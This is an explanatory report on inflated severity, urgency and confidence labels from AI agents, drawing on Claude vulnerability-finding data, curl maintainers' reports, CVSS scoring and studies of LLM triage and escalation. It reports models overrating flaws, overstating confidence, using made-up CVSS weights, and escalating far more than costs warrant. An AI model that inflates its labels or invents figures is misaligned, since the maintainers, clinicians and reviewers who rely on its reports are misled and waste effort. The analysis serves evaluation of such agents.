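# Inflated severity, urgency and confidence labels from AI agents

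## Severity, urgency and confidence labels, and what counts as inflating them

AI agents now search code for security flaws, sort patients in emergency departments and route customers' requests. They usually attach a label to each item they pass on, which is a short rating such as "critical", "urgent" or "95% confident". People and other programs use these labels to decide what to handle first, because reading everything in full would take too long.

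Suppose a security agent scans an open-source library and marks one finding "critical". The library's maintainer sets aside the next release and spends the afternoon trying to reproduce the flaw. Choosing the label took the agent no effort, but the maintainer finds out whether it was right only after doing this work.

In May 2026, the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, received an AI model's report of five security flaws. The project's founder, Stenberg (2026), writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the security team spent hours investigating the list and found one low-severity flaw, three false alarms and one ordinary bug. Later that year, the team brought a release forward by a few weeks because another report described a flaw that they rated HIGH. By Stenberg's count, they had given that rating to only two published flaws since 2021.

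### Four ratings of one item

Suppose an agent finds that a function in an image library writes past the end of its memory when it receives a malformed file. An attacker who got such a file to the function could take over the machine. But no program calls the function any more, and nobody outside can reach it.

Severity is how much harm an item would do if it is what the agent says it is, and in this case the harm would be grave. Urgency is how soon somebody must handle the item to avoid that harm. Here next month will do, provided nobody starts using the function before then, so "critical" is defensible as a severity label but not as an urgency label. Priority is the item's place in the queue. It depends on severity, urgency and what else is waiting, so the same flaw may come first in a quiet week and fortieth in a busy one. A confidence label states, as a number or a word, how probable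 the agent thinks it is that its claim is right. An agent that has run the function and watched it crash may fairly say 99%.

Findings like this one are common enough that Anthropic has a label for them, "won't fix", on its public dashboard of the flaws its Claude models find in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic counts some of these findings as real, including bugs in code that "isn't typically reachable".

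Emergency nurses sometimes confuse urgency with priority in a similar way. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) warns that nurses in crowded departments have tended to rate patients by the number of free beds instead of by their physical state. A patient who needs a bed now is still urgent when none is free. If the nurse lowers the rating to match the beds, the next person to read it can't tell that the patient is urgent.

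### Two scales

Most software flaws get their severity from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates them from 0 to 10. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026), a study of how language models score bug reports, describes version 3. An assessor answers eight questions about the flaw: four on how easily an attacker can exploit it, three on the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and one on whether the damage crosses into systems under a different authority. Each answer has a numerical weight, and a fixed formula turns the weights into a score. A score of 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 is low.

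The severity bands are conventions, and they have changed over time. According to NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, CVSS version 2 had no "critical" band, and "high" ran from 7.0 to 10.0. A rise in "critical" ratings after the move to a later version would therefore prove nothing about the raters.

FIRST, which maintains CVSS, states in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score measures severity, not risk. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* treats base scores as a worst case that each organisation must adjust to its own circumstances before setting priorities. Many organisations sort by the base score anyway. The curl team doesn't use CVSS and instead rates severity with one of four words.

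Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) for triage, the quick sorting of patients on arrival. It has five levels, with level 1 the most urgent. The nurse asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, and then whether the presentation is high-risk. For stable patients, the nurse estimates how many resources (tests, treatments) they will need and checks whether their vital signs warrant a more urgent level. Unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, the ESI rates patients without setting how long they should wait for a doctor.

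### Inflation

Inflation means labels that are on average higher than a stated reference standard gives for the same items. The reference standard is the rating or later outcome against which one judges the label: an expert's second opinion, say, or whether the patient in fact needed surgery. If an agent gives item $i$ the rating $a_i$ and the standard gives it $r_i$, inflation over $n$ items is

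$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-r_i)$$

Feng and colleagues use the same signed error, measured against the score that vendor and reporter had agreed on. On the ESI, the sign is reversed because lower numbers are more urgent. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with physicians and reported a negative average difference, which means the models rated cases as more urgent than the reference standard on average. This error is called over-triage, and the opposite error is under-triage.

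According to Anthropic's dashboard, outside security firms re-rated 1,868 of Claude's findings on a four-step scale from low to critical. Claude's rating was higher than the firm's in 169 cases, lower in 56 and the same in 1,643. On average, Claude rated findings about 0.08 of a step higher than the firms did, which is a small inflation.

The top label looks much worse. Of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, the firms agreed with the rating for 170, or 56%. This is the label's precision, the share of items carrying the label that deserve it. It doesn't measure inflation, because there is no step above critical and the firms could disagree only by rating a finding lower. Even a rater who errs at random, up as often as down, will seem to exaggerate if one looks only at the top label. This is why the measure of inflation is the average over all the items.

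Measured inflation also depends on which standard the labels are compared with. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that the software's own maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity bands, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. These are different findings from the firms' 1,868, so some of the contrast between the two sets may come from which findings maintainers get round to rating. Anthropic says that maintainers often apply project rules that Claude cannot see, and that one maintainer's "critical" may be another's "low". Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when the two disagree. That is a sensible way to settle disputes, but it doesn't make the maintainer's rating correct, so any figure for inflation is incomplete without the name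 of the standard used.

### What inflation is not

Random errors can be as large as systematic ones and still produce no inflation. An agent that scores half the flaws it rates 1.5 points too high and the other half 1.5 points too low has an inflation of zero, while one that scores them all 1.5 points too high has an inflation of 1.5. Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the order of a queue, whereas noise scrambles it. This qualifies Feng and colleagues' argument that systematic inflation is more dangerous than noise because it "silently reorders" a queue, while noise degrades it gracefully. Inflation does damage when a rule has a fixed threshold ("patch everything above 9.0 tonight"), when scores pile up at the top of the scale, or when some items rise more than others. Feng and colleagues observed the last of these, as their models rated almost none of the low-severity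 flaws as low.

An agent that reports a nonexistent flaw has made a false claim and should have given it a lower confidence label, whereas an agent that reports a real but minor flaw as severe has made a correct claim with too high a severity label. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its search for flaws in important software, gives figures for both. Of the 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical and reviewers had checked, 165 were not real, and another 493 were real but less severe than "high". The headline true-positive rate of 90.6% counts those 493 as correct. Rating false findings as severity zero gives a larger figure for inflation than excluding them, so it matters to say which method was used.

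More high labels may also mean more serious cases. If a hospital's share of level 1 patients doubles during a heatwave, the nurses may be rating patients the same way as before. Only comparing their labels with those the standard would give the same patients can show whether the labels are inflated.

The standard for a label can also change, as it did at curl. In November 2026, an Anthropic scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five, all as low. They classed 36 as "just bugs" and three as not even bugs, and the last was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned of. Stenberg thought the reports were good but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". He adds that the project had recently raised its own bar for "low", so some of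 the 36 might have been accepted as vulnerabilities a year earlier, even if the agent had rated them the same way.

An agent can inflate its labels without meaning to if it has never seen the project's severity rules or treats every unknown as the worst case. Not every high rating is a mistake, though, since an agent may deliberately warn too often where a missed case would do serious harm.

### A thousand tickets

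Inflated labels do the most harm when the reader is short of time. Suppose 50 of 1,000 support tickets are urgent, and there are two agents whose only possible action is to flag a ticket as urgent. Agent A flags 90% of the urgent tickets and 5% of the rest. Agent B flags 98% of the urgent tickets and 30% of the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent tickets flagged (of 50) | 45 | 49 |
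| Other tickets flagged (of 950) | about 47 | 285 |
| Flags in all | about 92 | 334 |
| Precision of the flag | 49% | 15% |
| Urgent tickets reached by a reader with time for 100 flagged tickets | 45 | about 15 |

B flagged more of the urgent tickets than A did, but B's reader finds only a third as many as A's. B's flags all look alike, so the reader takes them in the order they come, and only about one in seven is urgent. With unlimited time, B's reader would find four more urgent tickets than A's, but has to get through about 307 flags before pulling ahead. Choosing between the agents therefore requires knowing how many flags the reader can get through, as well as the agents' error rates.

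The table also shows how much precision depends on the number of ordinary tickets, here 950. Even A, which wrongly flags only one ordinary ticket in twenty, produces more undeserved flags than deserved ones, because ordinary tickets are so much more numerous. If 200 of the 1,000 tickets were urgent, A would produce 220 flags at the same error rates, and 82% of them would be deserved. A drop in precision is therefore weak evidence that an agent has started to exaggerate, since there may simply have been fewer urgent tickets that month.

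### Calibration

Confidence labels allow a stricter test, since a probability can be checked against what happens. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its claims prove right. For example, about 70% of the claims it labels 70% should prove right. Here are invented figures for two agents that each make 300 claims.

| Tag | Claims | Right, calibrated agent | Right, overconfident agent |
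|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 75 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 55 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 45 |

The overconfident agent's tags average about 72%, but about 58% of its claims are right, so its confidence is inflated by about 13 percentage points. The gap is widest for the claims with the highest tags, which a reader is most likely to act on without checking. No single row of the agent's log could have revealed the inflation, because even a well-calibrated agent should be wrong on about one in twenty of the claims it tags 95%.

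An agent can also have zero inflation on average and still be poorly calibrated. If it is overconfident in its strong claims and underconfident in its weak ones, the errors can cancel out even though nearly every label is misleading. Good calibration alone doesn't make labels useful either. An agent that labeled each of the 1,000 tickets "5% likely to be urgent" would be perfectly calibrated, but its labels wouldn't help the reader decide which tickets to handle first.

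### Labels that software reads

A maintainer who doubts a label can open the report and notice that nothing calls the function, but a program that receives only the label has no way to check it. CVSS ratings are designed for such programs. *CVSS v4*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, publishes the scale from "none" to "critical" as machine-readable data, so any tool can sort, block or raise an alarm based on the word. When a score is near the edge of a band, a small error can change the label. In one case that Feng and colleagues work through, a different reading of a single question moves the score by up to 1.4 points, which would be enough to raise a mid-range "high" to "critical".

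People then act on the tools' output. Stenberg describes users who deleted parts of their operating system because a security scanner raised an alert, and contracts that set deadlines for handling alerts whether or not the alerts matter.

An agent's label can also affect how work is prioritized before any maintainer sees it. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company's teams contact maintainers based on the severity of the findings and how many reports the maintainers already have. Outside firms re-rate many of the findings first. But by November 2026, Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 findings without this independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Those findings arrived with only the agent's own severity rating.

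## When a high rating is caution and when it is inflation

A missed emergency usually does far more harm than a false alarm. If a nurse checks on a patient who turns out to be fine, the hospital loses a few minutes, but a patient with untreated sepsis may die. An agent that flags many harmless cases may therefore be doing what its users need, so we can't tell whether its labels are inflated by counting its false alarms.

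### The cost threshold

Suppose an agent can either flag a case or leave it, and let $p$ be the probability that the case is a real emergency. Let $f$ be the cost of a false alarm and $m$ the cost of a miss, each measured against what the right decision would have cost. Flagging is a mistake if the case is harmless, so its expected cost is $(1-p)f$. Leaving the case is a mistake if it is an emergency, so its expected cost is $pm$. Flagging is cheaper when $(1-p)f < pm$, which rearranges to

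$$p > \frac{f}{f+m}$$

The general principle in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost given the probabilities.

If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging is 1/20, or 5%. Suppose 100 patients each have a 6% chance of being an emergency, and let $f$ be the harm from one false alarm. Flagging them all produces 94 false alarms on average, for a total harm of $94f$. Flagging none of them misses six emergencies on average, for a total harm of $6 \times 19f = 114f$. The agent should flag all 100, even though only about six will turn out to be emergencies.

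The loss from each error has to be measured against the right decision. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, score agents on whether they hand a case to a human. A missed handoff loses five points and a needless one loses one, but every correct decision earns a point. A missed handoff therefore scores six points below the right decision, and a needless one scores two points below it. The threshold for handing off is 2/(2+6), or 25%. Using the raw penalties of five and one would give one in six, which is too low.

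### Keeping the estimate apart from the action

Caution can justify acting on a 6% chance, but it doesn't justify reporting the 6% as 30%. A cautious agent should lower its threshold for action and still report probability and severity accurately. If it puts the chance at 6%, it can say so and recommend an immediate check.

If an agent raises its probability estimates to be cautious when the decision threshold already allows for caution, the caution counts twice. Suppose a hospital sets its threshold at 5% because a miss is much worse than an unnecessary check, and the agent adds three percentage points to every probability to be safe. The hospital will then check every patient whose true probability is above 2%. For a patient at 2%, checking has an expected cost of $0.98f$, where $f$ is the cost of an unnecessary check, while not checking has an expected cost of $0.38f$.

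Readers also differ in how much worse a missed problem is for them than a false alarm. A ward with a ratio of 19 should act at a probability of 5%, but a clinic that phones all its patients the next day anyway may have a ratio of 4, and should act at 20%. If the agent reports an accurate 10%, the ward should act and the clinic should wait. If the agent reports 25% to make sure the ward acts, the clinic acts too and wastes its time.

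Inflated estimates are also harder to check. If an agent raises its estimates out of caution, perhaps because its training penalized misses more than false alarms, nobody can tell from a high number whether the agent misjudged the case or was deliberately cautious.

### Thresholds that nobody chose

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured estimates and thresholds separately. In their model, an agent makes a prediction and then either acts on it or escalates to a human. Escalating costs the human's labour, $c_\ell$, and acting on a wrong prediction costs $c_w$. If $p$ now stands for the probability that the prediction is right, the agent should act when

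$$p > 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

By the same rule as before, the agent should escalate when its chance of being wrong is above $c_\ell/c_w$, because a needless escalation costs $c_\ell$ and a missed one costs $c_w - c_\ell$ more than escalating would have. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that if an agent uses this threshold but its probabilities are all too high or all too low by a fixed amount, the expected cost rises with the size of the error.

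They then tested eight language models on hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. Each model made a prediction, was shown it again, and then either acted on it or escalated. Most prompts stated how accurate a simple rule was, for example that 91% of loan applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The researchers varied the stated accuracy to estimate the point at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

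The thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the hint stated 100% accuracy. GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error cost about twice as much as a human review, and Llama 4 Maverick, at 92%, as if it cost about twelve times as much. The prompts in these runs gave no costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that switched models could see its reviewers' workload change severalfold on the same cases.

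The researchers also removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was higher than the model's actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The models didn't state a probability, so this is overconfidence in behaviour, not in a confidence label. Confidence didn't predict caution. Mixtral 8x7B's inferred estimate was 97%, yet it was among the models most inclined to escalate. GPT-5-mini's was below its actual accuracy in most conditions, yet it was the model most inclined to act. For a given threshold, such overconfidence leads to too few escalations, so inflated confidence can accompany too few warnings.

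Telling a model how much worse a wrong answer is than escalating helps some models more than others. If a wrong answer is four times as bad, the model should act only when it is at least 75% confident that its answer is right. Including this ratio in the prompt raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and escalating from 65% to 76%, and longer reasoning raised it to 87%. Qwen3.5-9B went from 62% to 64%, and reached 79% only with extended reasoning switched on. Fine-tuning on worked examples of such calculations did better still.

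A general warning is less reliable than a ratio. Zheng and colleagues told five small open models that missed escalations were more harmful than unnecessary ones, and the models still missed 32% to 97% of required escalations. One of them, Gemma-3-4B, missed 36% with a shorter prompt and 48% with the longer prompt that contained this warning, because it more often asked for clarification instead of escalating. The cases were synthetic and a single author decided the right answers, so these rates shouldn't be read as clinical error rates. But they are a reason not to assume that AI agents err on the side of caution by default.

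### When the level is the action

Some scales define each level by the response it calls for, so one label combines the estimate and the action. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called Sentinel that rates the blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings that patients take at home. "Emergency" means that a clinician should contact the patient within 60 minutes, "urgent" means within 24 hours, and "monitor" means a review within 14 days. Under a tie-breaker rule, raters must choose "emergency" if an immediate risk is uncertain but possible.

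On such a scale, "emergency" can be the correct label for a patient who turns out to be fine, because caution is part of the definition. A fair reference standard is the level a well-informed clinician would choose under the same rules, since one patient's outcome can't show whether the label was right.

Six clinicians rated 500 readings under those rules, three to each reading. A majority agreed on a level for 467 readings. Sentinel's rating was higher than the majority's in 105 of these (22.5%) and lower in 38 (8.1%). The tie-breaker alone can't explain this, since the clinicians had it too. But their ratings were an unreliable standard. Any two clinicians agreed on only about 60% of readings, and the share rated "emergency" ranged from 0.8% for one clinician to 16% for another.

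Two physicians then independently re-graded the 17 cases in which Sentinel had gone at least two levels above the majority.

| Physician's new grade | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|
| At or above Sentinel's level | 7 | 11 |
| Above the majority's level but below Sentinel's | 8 | 5 |
| Same as the majority's level | 2 | 1 |

Kim and colleagues count the first two rows as upholding the agent, which gives 88% and 94%. In one of these cases, an 87-year-old woman had left hospital the day before and gained more than five kilograms in about two days, a sign that she was retaining fluid. The majority had rated her weight reading "not an issue", while Sentinel had rated it "urgent". One physician agreed with Sentinel and the other chose "emergency".

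Disagreement with a human label therefore doesn't prove inflation, because the human label may be too low. But Sentinel's label was still too high in ten of the 17 re-graded cases by the first physician's grades, and in six by the second's. Both physicians could see the agent's reasoning and the original ratings, which may have swayed them, and the company that runs Sentinel paid for the study. No physician re-graded the other 88 cases, where Sentinel's label was one level above the majority's. Some of its high ratings were plainly mistakes, such as those it gave to normal blood pressure readings because the patient's pressure had swung widely in the past.

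### Worst cases by convention

For library code, the "reasonable worst case" behind a CVSS base score can be far worse than what most users face. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* gives the example of a flaw in a library that converts images. The assessor can't know which programs will use the library, so they should assume that one of them accepts images from strangers over a network, passes them on unchecked and runs with high privileges, and they should write these assumptions down. Anyone who builds the library into a product must score the flaw again for that product, and if the product never calls the faulty function, the score is 0.

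An agent that rates such a flaw "critical" for the library follows the convention, but it inflates the severity if it copies that rating into a report on a product that never calls the function.

The word "reasonable" also sets a limit. In another of FIRST's examples, an attacker can make a web server reveal the administrator's password. The assessor should count only the loss of confidentiality, because nobody knows whether the attacker can reach a login page. An agent that assumes a complete takeover has gone beyond the worst case that CVSS allows.

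When information about a flaw is missing, NVD staff assume the worst value, so a flaw published without any details scores 10.0, according to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*. This may be prudent, but a reader who sees 10.0 can't tell whether the flaw is known to be that severe or nobody has described it. Marking the missing values as unknown would show the difference.

It isn't always clear whether a high score comes from the worst-case convention or from a mistake. Stenberg (2025), in *CVSS is dead to us*, describes a curl flaw that the project's security team had rated low. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave it 9.1, which is critical. Stenberg asked for 5.3, and within ninety minutes CISA had changed the score to 3.4 without explanation. Scoring for the worst case could hardly produce both 9.1 and 3.4 for the same flaw, so the first score looks like a mistake. Stenberg thinks such errors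 are inevitable when a few people score flaws in thousands of products they don't know. He also argues that no single score can suit everyone who uses a library, and that users should set their own.

### A reader the agent cannot see

A false alarm does more harm when the reader is busy. A needless check takes a nurse ten minutes, and on a busy night that time comes out of another patient's care. If this lowers the ratio of $m$ to $f$ from 19 to 4, the threshold rises from 5% to 20%. A nurse with time for only 20 checks should pick the 20 patients for whom the expected harm of a missed emergency is greatest. If the possible emergencies are equally grave, those are the 20 patients most likely to have one.

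An agent that sees one patient at a time can't work out the right threshold, but it can report an accurate probability and leave the threshold to a nurse or a program that sees the whole queue. If the agent guessed how busy the nurse was and adjusted its label to match, it would repeat the error of triage nurses who rate patients according to how many beds are free. If the agent has to decide alone whether to raise an alarm, somebody must tell it how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. Zheng and colleagues fixed these weights before running their tests, and they want anyone who deploys such an agent to set them with the responsible clinical team.

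### Two fields instead of one

Readers may not work out whether a probability is high enough to act on. A tired nurse who reads "6% chance of sepsis" may move on, even though 6% is above the threshold, whereas the word "urgent" would have got the patient seen. An agent could address this by putting "6% chance of sepsis" in one field and the recommended action, "check now", in another. The nurse can then follow the recommendation without working out a threshold, and the estimate remains accurate for anyone who needs it.

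CVSS version 4 already has a similar feature. CERT/CC's *Provider Urgency* describes an optional field in which a software supplier can state how urgent it considers a flaw, with values such as "clear" for no urgency and "green" for reduced urgency. The supplier can mark a severe flaw as one that can wait without changing its severity score. In addition to its four levels, Sentinel names a type of follow-up, such as patient education or urgent review, though Kim and colleagues didn't test the quality of those recommendations.

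The second field has to reach the reader. In a comment under Stenberg's post, a developer of scanning software writes that curl publishes its own severity word with each flaw, but that the word seems to be missing from the central database's feed. A scanner that relies on that feed has only the CVSS score.

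## Severity ratings by AI in software security and code review

Security flaws often get a second severity rating from somebody who knows the code, and many of those ratings are public, so AI severity labels are easier to check here than in most fields. Feng and colleagues checked such labels on reports from Huntr, a platform that rewards outside researchers for reporting flaws to software vendors.

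The study asked eight language models to score 240 reports for which the vendor and researcher had agreed on the answers to all eight CVSS questions. Some prompts asked the model to reason step by step, some included a worked example, and some did both. In total, the study tested 30 combinations of model and prompt.

The two best combinations put 49.58% of the reports in the right severity band. Always answering "medium" would have got 39.17% right, and a simple program that counted words and word pairs got 42.92%. The margin of error is about six percentage points, so the best models' lead over the word counter may be partly luck. Fine-tuning a small model raised the figure to 56.25%, but the researchers chose the training settings using results on the same 240 reports, which inflates the figure.

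The combinations scored between 45.4% and 91% of the reports too high and between 7.2% and 47.9% too low. The upward lean was stronger in some combinations than in others. The combination that scored 47.9% of reports too low can have scored at most 52.1% too high, which is close to balanced. These shares count a score 0.1 points too high the same as one four points too high.

The severity bands give clearer evidence. When the prompt included a worked example but didn't ask for reasoning, no model rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports as low, and seven of the eight models put too many reports in the "high" band. Unsure raters may drift towards the middle of the scale, but that doesn't explain why the language models so often overfilled "high", because such drift should overfill "medium", as the word counter did. It would, however, make low ratings disappear, and it fits Qwen2.5-7B's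 results, which rated only two reports critical when 43 deserved it.

Some of the mistakes were in arithmetic. For one set of answers that the formula scores at 10.0, both DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B gave 9.8. DeepSeek-R1 relied on a result supposedly recalled from the official calculator, and Llama used a made-up weight. Feng and colleagues suggest having the model answer only the eight questions and using a program to calculate the score.

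### How a misreading becomes a "critical"

The formula in CVSS version 3 adds a number for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw to a number for the damage. Take a flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet, without an account, special conditions or a victim's help. Its exploitability is

$$8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 3.89$$

If the damage stays within one authority, the impact is

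$$6.42 \times \left[1-(1-c)(1-i)(1-a)\right]$$

where $c$, $i$ and $a$ stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. The score is the sum, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

Suppose the flaw only lets an attacker change a few unimportant records, so that $i$ is 0.22 and the other two are 0. The impact is 1.41 and the score is 5.3. If a model rates all three losses as high, the impact is 5.87 and the score is 9.8.

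| Reading of the same flaw | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss of integrity only | 5.3 | Medium |
| High loss of confidentiality as well | 8.2 | High |
| High loss of all three | 9.8 | Critical |
| High loss of all three, and the damage crosses into another authority | 10.0 | Critical |

One wrong answer is enough to raise this flaw's rating from medium to high. To find out why the models gave such answers, Feng and colleagues closely read the models' explanations for four reports and found three recurring misreadings.

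AI models can rate a flaw by harm that it only makes possible. One vulnerability report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files and so, for instance, plant login keys on the machine. The vendor and the researcher had agreed that the flaw caused no loss of confidentiality, because it discloses nothing itself. Every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss as high. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that overwriting files would let the attacker run code, which would expose data.

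That reasoning is defensible, since an attacker who has planted login keys probably can read the data. It's unclear how many steps of an attack the score should include. Feng and colleagues would count whatever the attacker can do right after exploiting the flaw, but they concede that CVSS doesn't define this point.

**The models treated large harm as crossing a security boundary.** The CVSS specification gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise all the computer's system files. The damage is severe, but according to the specification it crosses no boundary, because Word and the files it opens fall under the same authority. All eight models classified the flaw as crossing one. For the flaw with a low loss of integrity, this mistake alone would raise the score from 5.3 to 5.8.

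The models often described a report as incomplete and then gave it a higher severity. They were least accurate on flaws whose severity depends on circumstances that reports rarely describe. Median accuracy was 28.6% for flaws that let users upload dangerous files, compared with 62.5% for access-control flaws, though there were few reports of most types. Feng and colleagues point out that one plausible attack is enough to justify a high score, whereas a low score requires showing that no worse attack exists. Bug reports seldom contain the evidence needed to rule out a worse attack.

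Assuming the worst case is partly a human habit too, since NVD and FIRST have conventions for doing so. If a model follows those conventions, its severity ratings may look inflated next to the vendor's even though the model broke no rule.

The three misreadings fit the overall pattern of errors, but nobody has counted how often each one occurs across the 240 reports.

### Two newer models

All eight models were old when the study appeared. Feng and colleagues also gave four reports to two recent Claude models, Haiku 5.5 without tools and the stronger Opus 5.5 with the CVSS specification and a calculation tool. Four reports are too few to measure accuracy, but they show which of the old mistakes remained.

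Opus computed every score correctly. A current frontier model also answered the Word question correctly, although it may have memorized the example from the specification. When the prompt allowed "undetermined" as an answer, both Claude models chose it for how the attacker reaches the flaw and what privileges the attacker needs in all three reports about library code. The older models were not given that option, so the prompt may have caused some of their worst-case answers.

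But Opus still treated possible harm as actual harm. One report described a website that let users change their account's e-mail address without entering their password. Opus reasoned that an attacker could change the address, request a password reset and take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed. It scored the flaw 6.1, which was higher than NVD's 3.5 but lower than the 8.1 published on Huntr.

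The two published scores differed on three of the four reports. Some of what the main test counted as errors may therefore be disagreements between qualified raters, and nobody knows how well a perfect rater would score against these labels.

### Claude's ratings of its own findings

People found the flaws and wrote the reports in the Huntr test, but Anthropic's data cover flaws that its Claude models found themselves. The company began publishing these data in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and "overwhelmingly" agreed with its severity ratings.

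Four more comparisons followed, three of which were mentioned earlier: Anthropic's from May, the November one on its dashboard, and one by Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports the fourth, in which the software supply-chain company Echo examined 27 of Mythos's findings that had received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software flaws.

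| Findings compared | Second rating from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 198 reports, April | Contractors | 89% in the same band, 98% within one band |
| 1,752 rated high or critical by Mythos, May | Mostly outside firms | 62.4% confirmed as high or critical |
| 27 with CVE numbers | Independent scorers and maintainers | 13 rated too high, 1 too low |
| Findings that maintainers had rated, September | Maintainers | High or critical: 91.5% by Claude, 51.3% by maintainers |
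| 1,868 on the public ledger, November | Outside firms | 88% in the same band, 9% too high, 3% too low |

The April figure describes a favourable sample. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) objected at the time that the public couldn't tell how often Mythos had flagged sound code. Anthropic's May figures gave that rate for the findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. Of the findings that proved real, reviewers confirmed only 69% as high or critical. That share would have been at least 89% if 89% of these ratings had been exactly right.

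A sample chosen for its high ratings can't prove inflation by itself. Mythos rated another 16,817 candidate findings medium or low, and hardly anyone had checked whether some of those ratings were too low.

The November table does include medium and low ratings and again shows close agreement, but most of the downgrades seem to be missing from it. It covers a longer period than the May figures, yet contains only 57 real findings that reviewers lowered from high or critical to medium or low, compared with 493 in May.

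The likely reason is that the table includes only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by then, but maintainers had received only 1,862 of them. Anthropic gives priority to findings rated high or critical, so those a firm has downgraded tend to wait while those it has upgraded move ahead. The table's average of 0.08 of a step too high therefore probably understates how much Claude inflated its ratings.

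The 88% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the firms rated 1,222 of the 1,868 findings as high. A rater who always answered "high" would have agreed with them 65% of the time. Claude did much better, and its lead over a constant answer was about twice that of the best models in the Huntr test.

Echo's sample shows the largest measured average inflation. Mythos rated eight of the 27 flaws critical, 15 high, four medium and none low. After review, there were one critical, 16 high, eight medium and two low. Only one of the eight original "critical" ratings held. In total, Mythos's ratings were 15 steps too high, an average of 0.56 of a step per flaw. The sample is small, though, and includes only flaws that had already been published.

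None of these comparisons is neutral. Anthropic sells the model, while VulnCheck and Echo sell products that help companies deal with vulnerabilities. Claude's rating may also have swayed the firms' reviewers if they could see it before choosing their own.

### Two "critical" flaws that weren't

Temporal Server runs long jobs, called workflows, for many users on shared machines, and separates the users into "namespaces". Mythos found a way for one user to interfere with another's workflows and rated the flaw critical. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-5199 Detail*, the attacker must already be allowed to make changes in a namespace of their own, and must know or guess the identifier of the victim's workflow. The attack also requires that the server's internal components have access across namespaces. Temporal scored the flaw 2.3, which is low.

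The vendor assigned that score, and NVD hadn't given its own. The flaw also affected Temporal's cloud service when attacker and victim shared the same part of the system. A customer of that service might reasonably rate the flaw "medium", but "critical" is harder to justify.

The other case is MinIO, a file storage system. NVD's *CVE-2026-42600 Detail* describes a flaw that lets an attacker who already has the cluster's root token read files outside the storage drives. Mythos rated it critical, an outside firm rated it high, and MinIO settled on medium. The published score is 6.9, just below the "high" band, so the firm and MinIO hardly disagreed. Mythos's rating implies a score of at least 9.0.

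In both cases, Mythos seems to have rated what an attacker could do and given too little weight to what the attacker would need beforehand. Anthropic says the outside firms take account of project rules that Claude can't see, "which is why their assessments tend to be lower". This explanation fits Temporal, where the danger depends on the server's configuration. It fits MinIO less well, because the server's own code presumably checks for the root token.

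Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, complained that the ledger gave severity labels without the CVSS metric values behind them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Claude misjudged the damage, the preconditions or something else. In September, he suggested that the model was making a generic judgement because no severity expert had written its prompt. The instructions described by Carlini and colleagues are consistent with his suggestion. They asked one agent, in essence, to find a vulnerability in a program, and a final agent to confirm that the report was "real and interesting". Neither instruction, as summarised, includes a severity scale.

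### Ordinary bugs reported as vulnerabilities

Anthropic reports in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The company adds that maintainers used to receive "mostly slop" from language models and now receive high-quality reports.

OSS Scanner, the service announced there, sent curl the 45 reports described earlier. The maintainers classed most of them as ordinary bugs.

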